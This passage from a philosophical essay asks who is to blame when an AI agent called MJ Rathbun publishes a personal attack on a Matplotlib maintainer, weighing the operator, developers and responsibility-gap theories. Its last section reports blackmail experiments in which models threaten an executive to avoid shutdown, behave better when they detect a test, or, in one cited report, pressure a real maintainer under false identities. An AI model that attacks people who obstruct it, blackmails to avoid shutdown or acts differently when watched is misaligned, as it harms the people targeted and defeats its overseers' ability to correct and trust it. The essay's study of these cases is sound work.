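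Gogoshin also assumes here that AI systems cannot be responsible, though she was more willing to call machines responsible in 2021. She proposes that everyone with a legitimate stake in a system should have to agree to its use beforehand, knowing what it does, how often it fails and how badly. Matplotlib's maintainers had no such choice about MJ Rathbun, since they learned of its release only when it sent them code.

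### Responsibility laundering

The main objection to blaming machines is that it lets people escape blame. Adam Schiavi, an intensive-care doctor and bioethicist at Johns Hopkins, calls this responsibility laundering in *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem*, a March 2026 opinion piece in Undark that begins with Shambaugh's case. He imagines people saying, "It wasn't me. The agent/bot/system did it."

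Schiavi draws on medicine, where a doctor may make a justified decision and still feel responsible for what it did to the patient. He argues that someone has to take responsibility for the harm a decision leaves behind, and that an AI agent can't. It can produce reasons and simulate regret, but it "cannot truly bear sanction, repair the damage, apologize, ask forgiveness". An agent can in fact repair some damage, for example by taking down a post, even if it cannot be sorry. But Schiavi is right that the agent had nothing to lose if it left the damage unrepaired.

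He proposes giving agents limited permissions instead of personhood. A publicly named person would authorise an agent to do certain things, to certain people and for certain purposes, and would be responsible for its actions even if it exceeded those limits. The named person could always switch the agent off, and anyone it harmed could trace its actions to that person. Under this scheme, MJ Rathbun's permission to blog about its work would not have covered a post about a maintainer's character, and Shambaugh would have known from the start whom to contact.

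Schiavi mainly argues against legal personhood for AI, which Altehenger and Menges do not propose. They accept, however, that blaming a machine may draw attention away from a designer or company that deserves blame. They reply that the benefits of blaming the machine are only one consideration, so it may sometimes be better to blame the company alone. Sometimes no human deserves blame, so blaming the machine shields no one. And sometimes the person at fault isn't available when the victim needs support. Shambaugh was in this last position for six days, when he could address only the agent directly.

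In his reply on the pull request, he criticised the agent without excusing its operator, which suggests that criticising one needn't mean excusing the other. Refusing to blame machines also wouldn't prevent laundering, because people can excuse themselves just as well by saying that a machine caused something as by saying that it was morally responsible. A shop assistant who tells a customer that the computer won't allow a refund is excusing himself without calling the computer wicked.

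A person can also mention a machine's part in a mistake without using it as an excuse. In the statement 404 Media reported, Edwards explained what ChatGPT had done and accepted responsibility for using it, although Pixel Envy's headline described him as blaming AI tools.

### How people blame machines in experiments

Psychologists can help determine whether blaming a machine leads people to blame the humans behind it less. Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, cite an earlier finding that the more people blamed an AI system, the less they blamed its owners, users or designers. This supports Schiavi's worry, but it doesn't show which judgement came first. Someone who already thought the designers had been careful might blame the machine more for that reason.

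Their own experiment measured how readily people blame a machine and whether they think it has a guilty mind. They recruited 614 people in the United States on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and analysed the answers of the 513 who passed an attention check and did not rush. Each participant read one version of a story about Jarvis, who manages potato fields for a farming company and uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Jarvis was an employee, a subcontracting company, or an AI robot that could make its own decisions. In half of the versions Jarvis knew about the pollution, and in the other half Jarvis did not. In some versions, a dry season left many people seriously ill, and in others heavy rain diluted the fertiliser and nobody suffered.

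Participants rated from 1 to 7 how wrong the act was, how much blame Jarvis deserved, and whether Jarvis had known about the pollution and wanted it. They thought the act was about equally wrong whichever type of agent did it. Whether Jarvis knew affected blame the most, with an effect size of 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.04 for the type of agent.

When the robot's pollution made people ill, participants blamed the robot less than the employee or the company. Surprisingly, they also blamed it less than they blamed a robot whose pollution had harmed nobody. Stuart and Kneer call this second result the inverse outcome effect, because people tend to blame a human more when the outcome is worse. They suggest that once someone has been hurt, people want a human to answer for it and so blame the machine less. If so, laundering should be least successful when the harm is greatest.

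The experiment did not test this idea. Participants rated only Jarvis and were not asked how much they blamed the farming company that used the robot or the people who built it. The evidence for a difference between the harmful and harmless robots is also statistically weak. The difference was barely significant when the robot knew about the pollution (p = 0.047) and not significant when it did not (p = 0.078).

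Stuart and Kneer also tested whether people mean it literally when they say that a robot knows something. They showed participants four statements together, saying that Jarvis knew about the pollution, "knew" about it in quotation marks, had information about it, or was aware of it. If people were speaking loosely about the robot, they should have preferred the weaker statements more for the robot than for the human, but they did not. However, participants had read in the relevant versions of the story that Jarvis knew, so those who agreed may have just been accepting what they were told. Nobody is given such a statement about an agent like MJ Rathbun, and people disagree about whether it knew that its accusations were unfair.

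Other studies in Stuart and Kneer's review conflict with their results and with each other. Bertram Malle and colleagues found that roughly 60–70% of participants were comfortable blaming artificial agents for breaking moral norms. In research on car accidents, Joo-Wha Hong found that people blamed AI drivers more than human drivers, and that the difference grew with the harm, which is close to the opposite of the inverse outcome effect. When Hong and Dmitri Williams described a parole decision based on racist assumptions, people blamed the human and the AI equally. Daniel Shank and colleagues used scenarios based on real events, including one in which an AI posted hate speech on Twitter. Their participants typically thought the AI was somewhat at fault, but less so than a human.

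Of these cases, the hate speech one is closest to MJ Rathbun's, so Shank's result may be the best guide to how people would judge it. But the experiments differ in the harm, the kind of machine and whether a human was supervising, and any of these might explain why the results disagree. They also all predate ChatGPT, and many people now know much better what dealing with a language model is like. Stuart and Kneer's participants had no part in the story they read, whereas an operator whose agent has hurt someone has a stronger motive to blame the machine.

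If the inverse outcome effect is real, it could also interfere with using blame to improve behaviour. Suppose developers train an agent on people's criticism, and people criticise it more mildly for taking a risk that ends in disaster than for taking the same risk when it turns out well. Stuart and Kneer warn that the agent could learn to prefer situations in which it knowingly runs a higher risk of harming people.

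## Whether the people behind the agent carry all the blame

Someone who thinks MJ Rathbun deserves no blame may think the people behind it deserve all of it. People built the software, and one person set it running and left it alone. If a heater starts a fire overnight, we ask who left it on and why its makers gave it no cut-off switch, rather than blaming the heater.

### What the operator could control and foresee

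If the operator's account is true, he had no control over the wording of the post. But he decided to run the agent, gave it a public blog and told it to answer comments without him. He could also have stopped it at any time. People often control a risk without controlling the outcome. A woman who lets off a firework in a crowded street chooses to put everyone there at risk, even though she doesn't choose whose coat it burns.

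*The bot that bit back* (2026), a commentary on the case by the Berlin research institute HIIG, draws a similar legal distinction between responsibility for a particular harmful statement and responsibility for creating or running a system that can produce harmful statements. HIIG suggests that the second kind may fit better when no human decided what the agent would say.

What the operator knew is less clear. He says he has no idea why the agent wrote the post. Years earlier, Stanford HAI's *When Artificial Agents Lie, Defame, and Defraud, Who Is to Blame?* (2021), an essay by Stanford researchers, described a very similar case, in which an agent overhears its owner complaining about a coworker, logs on to Twitter and ruins the coworker's reputation with lies. Specialists could therefore foresee such an attack, but the operator may never have read anything like the essay.

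The information he had is better evidence. He knew that the agent would offer code to strangers, and projects often reject code. He had told it to blog often and to respond to people without asking him. If he wrote or had read the line about not letting humans bully it, he also had some idea how it might react to a rejection. He could not have known from this that the agent would look up a maintainer's personal details or invent facts about the maintainer, but a public quarrel with somebody who had rejected its code was an obvious possibility. If the agent added that line itself, he could have found it by opening a file about a page long.

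Checking the blog would also have taken little effort. The operator had asked for the blog so that he could follow the agent's work, so the attack appeared where he had chosen to supervise it. A commenter on Shambaugh's blog, who was building a different agent system, pointed out that an approval step would have held the post as a draft until the operator approved it.

The operator's conduct after the attack is easier to judge, because by then the agent had told him that people were reacting badly. In his statement, he says of his one-line reply, "I'm sure the mob expects more, okay I get it." The Decoder quotes his farewell to the agent, "we had good intentions, but things just didn't work out." Suppose a tree in a man's garden falls across a public path during a storm. He may be blameless for the fall, but not for leaving the tree there for six days after a neighbour complains. Similarly,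 the operator can deserve blame for leaving the agent running, however the post came to be written.

### Tracing and negligence

The operator may have been asleep when the agent published its attack. It can still make sense to blame him, just as we blame a man who stays up all night playing cards, falls asleep while driving home and hits a cyclist. The driver had no control when he crashed, but he did control his earlier decision to drive. Philosophers call this tracing, because they trace blame for a later harm back to an earlier choice that the person controlled. The operator's earlier choices include the instruction "you respond, dont ask me".

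Manuel Vargas has argued that tracing applies to fewer cases than people assume, because the person must have been able to foresee the harm at the earlier time. He imagines a teenager who deliberately makes himself obnoxious because the obnoxious boys seem more popular. Decades later, as a manager, he dismisses some employees with needless cruelty, and by then it doesn't occur to him to behave otherwise. At fifteen he could hardly have foreseen those dismissals. John Fischer and Neal Tognazzini reply that it is enough that he could foresee treating people badly in some way as a result of becoming obnoxious.

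So whether the operator could have foreseen the harm depends a lot on how specifically we describe it. He could not have foreseen a 1,100-word post about the insecurities of a Matplotlib maintainer. He could have foreseen that the agent would do something bad, but if that were enough, anyone who ran a program would be to blame for whatever harm it did. A description in between seems fairest, such as a public and unfair response to someone who had rejected the agent's code. By that standard, he could have foreseen the harm, so tracing makes him responsible for it.

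People can also be blamed for negligence. A negligent person fails to take the care that a reasonable person would take in her situation, and she may never notice that she is failing. George Sher gives the example of a mother who leaves the family dog in a hot car while she collects her children from school. A dispute at the school distracts her and she forgets the dog, which collapses. She may not have knowingly taken a risk at any earlier point, but Sher still thinks she is responsible. Philosophers who think innocent ignorance is always an excuse would disagree. The operator has less of an excuse than the mother, who simply forgot, because he had arranged not to hear about the agent's disputes.

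How much care is reasonable? In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand suggested comparing the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of harm without it (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). On his test, a person is negligent if she skips a precaution when

B < P × L.

Suppose reading a post before publication would take the operator three minutes, worth one dollar to him, and a personal attack would do its target 10,000 dollars' worth of harm in lost time and distress. He should then have read every post if more than one in 10,000 was likely to be such an attack. Nobody knows the real rate, but an operator who can't tell whether it is one in a hundred or one in a million has good reason to check the posts until he has a better idea.

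The operator's best defence is that nobody had established how much care was reasonable. OpenClaw was about three months old, and no agent was known to have attacked anyone in this way. That should reduce his blame somewhat. However, we usually expect more care from people who test something new on strangers, and he called the project a social experiment. A university researcher who experimented on volunteers without telling them would be in trouble even if nothing went wrong.

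### Dogs, children, employees and contractors

One of the AI professionals interviewed for *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems to dogs: if a dog bites you, you sue its owner. Dogs, like agents, act without orders and can surprise the people responsible for them. The comparison also offers the operator a defence, since we blame an owner less for a first bite by a dog that had always been friendly, and MJ Rathbun's earlier post about the pull request was harmless. But an operator can change an agent's temperament by typing a sentence into a file, which no owner can do with a dog. A dog can also bite only people who come near it, and a fence will keep it in. The operator protected his own data from the agent but left everyone else exposed to it.

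Parents are closer in one way, because they shape a child's character. David Enoch describes a teenager who commits a crime although his parents brought him up well. Enoch thinks there would be something wrong with a parent who merely pointed out, correctly, that the crime wasn't hers, and that she should take responsibility in some sense, perhaps by apologising for her son. If so, the operator owed Shambaugh an unconditional apology even if he had been careful. But parents have to let a teenager out of the house unsupervised or he will never grow up, and once he has grown up he can take the blame himself. The operator had no comparable reason to let MJ Rathbun publish unsupervised.

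An employer may have to pay for an employee's wrongs even if she did nothing wrong herself, and Stanford HAI suggests that this rule might be a precedent for agents that defame people. The rule fits MJ Rathbun quite well, because the operator had given it the jobs of blogging and dealing with comments, so the attack was part of its work, even if it did that work badly. The comparison is weaker for moral blame. A restaurant owner can normally rely on her cook to know that lying about whether a dish contains nuts is wrong, so if he lies anyway, most of the blame is his. If MJ Rathbun had no such understanding, the operator could rely only on his own conscience.

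A customer can leave the wiring to an electrician because he has training, a name and usually insurance, and will have to answer for the work if the house burns down. If he does it badly, we don't normally blame her. She may deserve blame only if she had reason to distrust him when she hired him, or asked for something dangerous. The operator also described a job and left the details to the agent, and would probably prefer to be judged like the customer. But if the agent cannot answer for anything, leaving the details to it did not pass the responsibility on.

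### The agent's argument about its operator

While its operator was still silent, MJ Rathbun posted a comment on its own website's repository, which Shambaugh reproduces, arguing that it is too simple to hold the operator responsible. It is worth testing the argument regardless of whether whatever produced it understood it. It has three parts:

1. A boss can correct, retrain or dismiss an employee, whereas the agent can operate only within the parameters it was given.
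2. The operator's guidance came after the incident, and a boss who says "don't do that again" afterwards bears less responsibility than one who "preaches restraint beforehand".
3. An operator can do little to correct an agent except add a note to its instructions.

The second part seems backwards, since warning an employee in advance is a way of taking care, but it may be partly right. A boss who warns everybody not to insult customers has clearly thought about the risk, so he can't claim surprise if he then sends out an employee he knows to be rude. A boss who corrects the employee only afterwards may not have known. But this compares a boss who knew with one who didn't, and if the second boss should have known, his late correction shows his negligence rather than reducing it.

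The third part is false, because the operator could read the agent's messages, rewrite its character, take away its access to the blog and switch it off. No boss has that much power over an employee. And if nobody could correct an agent once it was running, that would be a reason to take more care before starting it, as people do before launching a rocket.

According to the first part of the argument, the agent could act only within parameters that somebody else had set. If that is true, the operator is more responsible for the attack. The only part of the argument that helps him is the suggestion that he didn't foresee the attack, but a person can be at fault for failing to foresee something.

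### Developers and platforms

The developers of the language model had some general knowledge that the operator may have lacked. In June 2025, for example, Anthropic published tests in which models from several companies sometimes blackmailed a fictional executive who was going to replace them. A developer that knows its models can act against people who obstruct them has a duty to try to prevent it. But it cannot see each operator's personality file in advance, and a model that refused to write anything critical about a named person would be useless to journalists. How much blame a developer deserves depends on what it had tested and how easily its model could be led to attack someone. In this case, the operator switched between companies' models, so outsiders don't know which developer's model was involved.

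Shambaugh found that when he asked chatbots to research his case, their safety filters often ended the conversation. He took this as a sign that the big laboratories were regulating themselves, though he noted that it does nothing about open models running on people's own computers. Two commenters said the conversations ended because people had filled the agent's pages with a string of text that makes one company's models refuse to continue. If they were right, the refusals are weak evidence of how well the developers protect people like Shambaugh.

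OpenClaw's makers chose the defaults. In the standard personality file, they invite the agent to become someone and to revise its own character, and the operator could let it publish without approval. The file also tells the agent to report any changes to it, but that is a weak safeguard when the agent can edit the instruction. Shambaugh quotes Dania Durnas, a writer at a security company, who said of OpenClaw, "It's only useful when it's dangerous." If that is fair, its makers had reason to expect that some users would handle it badly. They can reply that each operator decides what to connect it to. Hundreds of people have also contributed to OpenClaw, and someone who only corrected a spelling mistake in its instructions bears no blame for what MJ Rathbun did.

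Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, puts the final responsibility on the agent's owner. He argues from Promise Theory, an account of cooperation between independent parties that he helped develop. In this theory, nobody can make a promise on behalf of anyone else, and each party answers for what it accepts from others. The software around a model doesn't have to act on the text the model returns, and the owner doesn't have to use the software. An owner who accepts the software's terms takes on the risk of using it, and the provider remains responsible only for serious bugs.

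This explains why an operator cannot simply blame the model, but it leaves out the person who got hurt. Shambaugh accepted no terms and used no part of the system. A firework company and its customer may agree on which of them pays for the customer's burnt hand, but their agreement cannot settle what either owes an injured passer-by. Burgess does allow that negligent policies anywhere in the chain could change how blame is divided.

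GitHub hosted the agent's account and blog. The company could hardly have read every post before publication, so its duties began mainly when someone complained. Shambaugh wants the law to require that agents be identifiable and traceable to their owners, and that platforms enforce this.

The developer can deserve more blame without the operator deserving less. If two people each leave a gate open and a horse escapes through both, neither is less careless because the other was careless too.

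### Blame under each explanation of the post

Whether any blame could be left over depends partly on what happened. If the operator ordered the attack, he deserves the same blame as if he had typed it himself, plus some for hiding behind a machine. If he saw it coming and let it happen, he deserves nearly as much, because he could have stopped it with one message. The developer would then be at fault only if its model should have refused.

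If a human was pretending to be an AI, that human is to blame for everything in the post, and the question of an agent's responsibility doesn't arise. Shambaugh gives these explanations, in which the attack was ordinary malice in disguise, a combined 25% chance.

In the remaining 75%, the agent wrote the post without an order, and the operator's fault is carelessness. His fault is worse if he wrote the combative lines in the personality file himself, because he could then have predicted roughly how the agent would behave. If the agent added them, perhaps after reading other agents' posts on Moltbook, he is to blame for letting it change its character without checking the result. More of the blame would then fall on OpenClaw's makers, who invited such changes in their default file. One commenter on Shambaugh's blog compared the operator to someone who pulls a trigger without looking, which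 fits if he wrote the file. Another compared him to someone who leaves a gun where a monkey can find it, which fits better if he didn't read the file.

### Whether something is left over

The operator may have been very careless, but did not accuse anyone of prejudice. If a person had written the post, we would blame that person for being unfair to Shambaugh, which is a different and more serious fault than failing to read a blog. The operator's carelessness may therefore not account for everything wrong with the post, which expresses a contempt for Shambaugh that nobody felt.

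Andreas Matthias gave the problem its name in *The responsibility gap* (2004). A driver is responsible for how he uses a car that works as its manual describes, but not for what happens when the brakes fail without warning, because he no longer has enough control. Matthias thought that people who use machines that learn always lack enough control. Since neither the maker nor the operator can predict what such a machine will do, he concluded, neither can be morally responsible for it. In his view, society must either give up these machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot bridge.

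His argument only partly fits MJ Rathbun. The agent was certainly difficult to predict, because it could revise its own instructions and the operator kept changing models, though the underlying model did not learn while the agent ran. But a driver whose brakes fail had good reason to trust them, and someone who knows that a machine is unpredictable does not. That person is more like a driver who has read that his brakes sometimes fail and drives down a steep hill anyway. Society may be unable to give up learning machines, but the operator could easily have given up this one or kept it away from a public blog.

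Matthias has not treated the gap as a reason to excuse everyone. In an interview with The Irish Times (2023), he argued that closing it requires confronting large technology firms such as Google and Apple, as well as rich people "who can afford to ignore every rule".

Others think some blame is left over because so many people are involved. If a hundred people are each slightly careless, the result can be terrible even though none of them did anything terrible, which is known as the problem of many hands. Nguyen and colleagues argue that with some AI systems, nobody can be held to account however hard people try. From 15 papers and 27 interviews, they identified 20 conditions that produce this result and turned each into a question. They then applied the questions to OpenClaw, using its documentation, Shambaugh's first post and a security analysis, and detected 17 of the 20 conditions. The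 chain of people behind an agent runs from the platform's developers through model companies, add-on authors and intermediaries to the operator, and a licence disclaims liability throughout.

They also noticed that the agent had a human-sounding name, a blog and several accounts, while nobody could find its operator. Observers who wanted to blame someone could therefore identify only the agent. People who worry about humanlike machines normally assume instead that everybody can see which party is the machine and which human runs it.

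A score of 17 out of 20 does not settle the matter, because several of the questions concern only the software. Nguyen and colleagues ask whether the AI system is a legal person, whether it has the characteristics of a natural person, and whether it can learn from consequences. Answering no to all three suggests that the agent cannot be held responsible for the post, but leaves open whether the operator can. Some other answers are doubtful. Nguyen and colleagues say that nobody with formal responsibility had the power to intervene, because OpenClaw has no central off switch, but the operator could stop his own agent. They also say the attack followed the pull request faster than any human could have intervened, but the agent opened the pull request on 9 February, two days before the attack, according to *Regulating the Machine Contributor* (Manita and Amari, 2026). The operator also let the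 agent post without his approval, which he could have required however quickly it worked.

When people are harmed, they look for someone who deserves punishment. In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), John Danaher argues that robots will cause more and more harm without being suitable targets, so people will want retribution and find nobody who deserves it. One danger is that they will punish somebody anyway. Shambaugh found clues to the operator's location and background but kept them to himself because he didn't think a witch hunt would be productive. An angry crowd with the same clues could easily have picked the wrong person.

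*Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* (2020) replies that we have reason to distrust the intuitive desire for retribution in such cases, so it cannot justify punishing anyone. That seems right about punishment when there is no clear candidate for blame. But Shambaugh's complaint doesn't depend on wanting somebody to suffer, since he could want only an honest explanation and a retraction and still find nobody to give them.

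### Replies to the gap

In 2019, Johannes Himmelreich disputed the assumption that a commander has no control over what an autonomous weapon does. He thinks a commander can be responsible because he is in command, even though the weapon selects the target. The AI agent's operator is in a similar position, except that he gave vaguer orders and watched less closely. A general who sent soldiers into a town with the order "respond how you want" would still be to blame, even if he couldn't predict what they would do.

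The reply is less convincing for a machine that acts on reasons of its own. IEET's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, which discusses work by the legal scholar Jain, points out that the size of the gap depends on how autonomous the robot is. On a strong definition, an autonomous robot acts for internal reasons and draws on its own experience. The more MJ Rathbun resembles such a robot, the less the operator's control explains what it did, but the agent itself also becomes a better candidate for blame. There is a gap only if the machine is too independent for its operator to be blamed for the attack, yet not capable enough to deserve the blame itself. MJ Rathbun may be such a machine, but that claim needs an argument.

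As the last section described, Tigard thinks it is a mistake to demand a culprit where neither a human nor a machine qualifies. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2020), he denies that technology creates a gap in responsibility. Pessimists and optimists about AI both believe the gap exists, but pessimists take it as a reason to stop, while optimists hope to bridge it. Tigard thinks our practices of responsibility are flexible enough to cope with new kinds of machine.

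Peter Königs asks those who believe in responsibility gaps to say exactly when one occurs and why it matters. Saying when one occurs is harder than it looks. Suppose a careless builder leaves a loose tile on a roof, and it falls and kills a pedestrian. Someone who threw the tile would be a murderer, but we don't think the lack of a murderer leaves a gap. We blame the builder for carelessness and put the rest down to bad luck. Someone who denies the gap in MJ Rathbun's case can argue similarly that if nothing in the agent meant to humiliate Shambaugh, there was no contempt to punish.

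Unlike a falling roof tile, the agent wrote 1,100 words about the person it harmed. The post is worded as a judgement on Shambaugh, strangers read it as one, and some of them agreed. Some blame may seem left over after the people behind the agent are held responsible because nobody can sincerely withdraw that judgement. That is a real loss for Shambaugh, but it doesn't follow that there is blame that nobody bears.

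*What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) argues that the concept of a gap is defective and would be clearer as two concepts, one about knowledge and one about control. A similar distinction helps here. Outsiders don't know who the operator is, what he told the agent or which model wrote the post, but a name and a set of logs would answer most of those questions. Whether the people in charge had too little control over the agent is a separate question, because they may have had plenty of control and not used it.

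Königs's second demand, to say why a gap would matter, also has supporters. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, argues that autonomous systems don't necessarily create a gap and that a gap isn't necessarily a problem. Danaher has come to think that some gaps are welcome. His *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* considers decisions where every option wrongs somebody, such as which of two patients gets the only bed. In such cases, he thinks, it may be a relief if no human has to carry the guilt. MJ Rathbun faced no such choice, because it could have left the maintainer alone without wronging anybody.

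### Accepting blame in advance

Some philosophers would rather prevent a responsibility gap than argue about whether one exists. In *A Comparative Defense of Self-initiated Prospective Moral Answerability for Autonomous Robot harm* (2023), Champagne and Tonkens propose that nobody should activate an autonomous robot until a person has publicly agreed to answer for whatever it does. They call this a blank cheque, since the person agrees without knowing what the robot will do and accepts blame and punishment if it does something terrible.

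Champagne and Tonkens compare the blank cheque with four alternatives. The first is to blame the robot, as the townspeople of Falaise blamed a pig in 1386 when they dressed it in a man's clothes and hanged it for harming infants. They consider this pretence, especially if the pig's owner goes unpunished. The second and third are to choose somebody to answer for the robot without her consent, either before the harm, which amounts to framing her, or after it, which makes her a scapegoat. The fourth is for somebody unconnected with the harm to volunteer afterwards, like a film star who asks to go to prison for a genocide. They think a decent community should turn such a martyr away. Only the blank cheque is both voluntary and early enough to make people think before they use the robot.

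The obvious objection is that blame requires fault. Maximilian Kiener accepts that a person can make herself answerable for harm by declaring that she is, but he denies that a declaration can make it fitting to blame someone who did nothing wrong. If a woman promises to take the blame for her brother's driving and he runs someone over, she may owe the victim money and an explanation, but she didn't drive badly. Champagne and Tonkens reply that the signer is connected to the harm because the robot would never have acted without the signature. But the robot wouldn't have acted without its battery either, and that doesn't make the person who sold the battery blameworthy. Their proposal is more convincing as a way to make someone answerable than as a way to make her blameworthy.

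Champagne and Tonkens limit their proposal to robots whose acts nobody can connect to any human. MJ Rathbun's operator is connected to his agent by the instructions he gave it, so the proposal does not make him a scapegoat, though a strict reading might suggest otherwise because he signed nothing. They also say that a person cannot vouch for a robot alone in her basement, because the promise has to be made to a community. If a rule requiring such a promise had existed in February, running the agent anonymously would have been a clear wrong, and nobody would have needed to ask what he could foresee.

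### Courts, legislators and open-source projects

Institutions have mostly decided that a human should be held responsible for what an AI system does. In Moffatt v. Air Canada (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia heard the case of Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died. A chatbot on the airline's website had wrongly told him that he could buy a ticket and claim the bereavement discount afterwards. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot said, and the tribunal remarked that the airline was in effect treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected the argument, found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and it concerned a company's own customer,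 who knew whom to sue.

A California law, Assembly Bill 316, rules out the same excuse. Under the law, which took effect on 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot escape liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still dispute that they caused the harm, that it was foreseeable, or that they rather than someone else were at fault. If a Californian court heard Shambaugh's case, the operator could not defend himself by saying that the agent acted on its own, but he could still argue that the attack was not foreseeable.

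Open-source projects have tried to make a person responsible for AI contributions before anything goes wrong. Manita and Amari compared the policies of six projects and foundations, scoring each out of 30 on matters such as disclosure, human oversight and enforcement. LLVM, a set of tools for building programming languages, scored highest with 20. Its policy treats the human contributor as the author of any AI-generated code, holds them "fully accountable" for it, and expects them to be able to answer questions about it. Matplotlib and OpenInfra scored 18, SymPy 12, the Apache Software Foundation 10 and the Linux Foundation 7. The last two scored low partly because their policies are mainly about copyright, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean an organization takes the problem less seriously.

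Only LLVM and matplotlib had rules that dealt explicitly with agents acting on their own. SymPy, an algebra library, had no such rule, and its developers noticed this when MJ Rathbun submitted code there too. According to a message on its mailing list, the existing policy assumed a responsible human, and "In the agent case no human will be held accountable for what it's doing". Manita proposed an amendment two days after the attack. By 7 May 2026, SymPy had not adopted it, and the discussion he had opened was unresolved.

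A policy that requires a human to vouch for the code applies the blank cheque idea on a small scale. It works well for people who care about their standing in the project. Matplotlib can close a pull request, ban an account and report it to GitHub, but an operator who stays anonymous can open another account in a few minutes.

None of these rules settles who deserves moral blame. The law often makes people pay for harm that wasn't their fault, because they profit from an activity or can insure against its risks. Nguyen and colleagues suggest doing this deliberately where an AI system cannot itself be accountable. An operator might then have to compensate a victim despite having been careful, or pay nothing despite having been careless, because no victim could find him or the harm didn't fit any legal category. No court has ruled on whether the post about Shambaugh was defamatory, but even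 without a ruling, the operator knows that he left it online after people complained.

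## Whether language-model agents act on moral reasons

Whether MJ Rathbun is a candidate for blame depends partly on whether an agent of its kind can recognise a moral reason and act on it. Experiments can help to answer that, and they bear directly on Semler's doubt that existing systems have the abilities moral agency requires. They will not persuade Véliz, who would still ask whether the agent feels anything, or Keshet, who would still ask whether it means what it writes.

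### What would count as evidence

A woman who finds a wallet on a train and hands it in may do so because the owner needs it back, or because she noticed a camera above the door. If she acted for the owner's sake, she would have acted differently if a relevant fact had changed, such as the wallet being her own. She would still have handed it in if only irrelevant facts had changed, such as the wallet's colour or whether the camera worked. And if she tells the clerk that the owner must be worried, that thought should have helped cause her action, rather than occurring to her only when he asked.

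These checks are a practical way to test for the reasons-responsiveness that Fischer and Ravizza require for moral responsibility. They are easier to run on an AI agent than on a person because researchers can rerun the agent in the same situation with one fact changed.

An agent that does something terrible may still recognise moral reasons. A man who keeps a lost wallet, knowing that its owner won't be able to pay her rent, has recognised a reason to return it and acted against it. An agent may also behave well without responding to moral reasons at all.

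### Blackmail at an invented company

The best-known experiments are Anthropic's blackmail tests of June 2025, *Agentic Misalignment*. A language model plays Alex, an email assistant at an invented company. The model learns from the inbox that an executive called Kyle is going to shut it down at five o'clock and is having an affair. It can accept the shutdown, or send emails arguing against it or threatening to expose the affair. *Narration-of-Thought* (Cooper and Velásquez, 2026) reports blackmail rates as high as 96%.

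Some models wrote that an act might be wrong before they did it. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) quote an example of reasoning they often saw, from a model with the goal of serving American interests. The model wrote that "using personal information as leverage could be considered blackmail", called this an ethical grey area, and decided to go ahead because a shutdown would stop it from pursuing its goal. A human wrongdoer might reason this way, but the model might also have written those words because stories about blackmail often include a moment of hesitation at that point.

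Changing the scenario helps separate these explanations. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) reran it on Qwen3.6-27B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, which blackmailed Kyle in 121 of 240 runs. A version they had trained, for a different purpose, to accept false statements in its instructions blackmailed him in only 33 of 240. Of the four goals they tried giving it, only putting practical results ahead of ethical concerns made blackmail more common, raising it from 11 to 23 of 60 runs. Goals such as bringing AI to market quickly or keeping client work going did not.

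This could mean that ethical concerns normally restrain the model a little and the instruction removed some of that restraint, or that the instruction told the model what sort of character to play. *Simple Role Assignment is Extraordinarily Effective for Safety Alignment* (2026) found an effect in the other direction when it gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 the role of a "principal", which reduced its blackmail rate from 65% to 11%. A role can bring duties with it, but exposure would hurt Kyle just as much whatever role the model had. GPT-4.1 evidently could refrain from blackmail, but the harm Kyle faced was usually not enough to make it do so.

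A model may behave well because it believes it is being tested, as a person may be honest because they have seen the camera on the train. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), a July 2026 follow-up to the 2025 tests, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7% when Anthropic's researchers suppressed its internal representations of being in a test. A model could have an innocent reason to behave worse in a test it recognised, since the executive it blackmails doesn't exist and can't be hurt. Sonnet 4.5 instead behaved better when it could recognise the test, so some of its restraint seems to have depended on believing it was being tested. It still refrained from blackmail in about 93% of runs after the suppression, though, and the suppression may have disturbed more than that belief.

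Telling a model that the situation is real seems to have less effect. Sutradhar and Roger told their trained version of Qwen that the mailbox was a live corporate account. The model blackmailed Kyle in 8, 13 or 20 of 120 runs, depending on where in the prompt they put this statement, compared with 13 when they left it out. The model had rarely written that it suspected a test, so the statement had little suspicion to remove.

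Many newer models do better on the original scenario. The Next Web (2026) reported Anthropic's claim that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, had scored zero. Cooper and Velásquez saw no harmful action from four models by OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, but they ran each combination of model, scenario and prompt only three times. A model that blackmails in one run out of ten would have a 73% chance of not doing so in three runs. A low rate does not always reflect restraint. The much smaller Qwen3-8B blackmailed Kyle in 1 of 400 runs, perhaps because it rarely connected the affair with the shutdown. Bad conduct also extends to real people. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) describes a UK AI Security Institute report of an agent that used false identities to pressure a real maintainer.

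### Learning the reasons as well as the rule

A child who has learned only not to take her sister's sweets may still take her brother's, but one who has learned why it is wrong will probably leave both alone. Kutasov and colleagues ran a similar comparison when they tried to stop Claude models from blackmailing people.

Researchers tested whether Claude Sonnet 4 would blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Its average rate of misconduct fell from 22% to 15% after they trained it on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant faced similar temptations and did not give in. When they then used examples in which the assistant also explained the ethical considerations behind its choice, the rate fell to about 3%.

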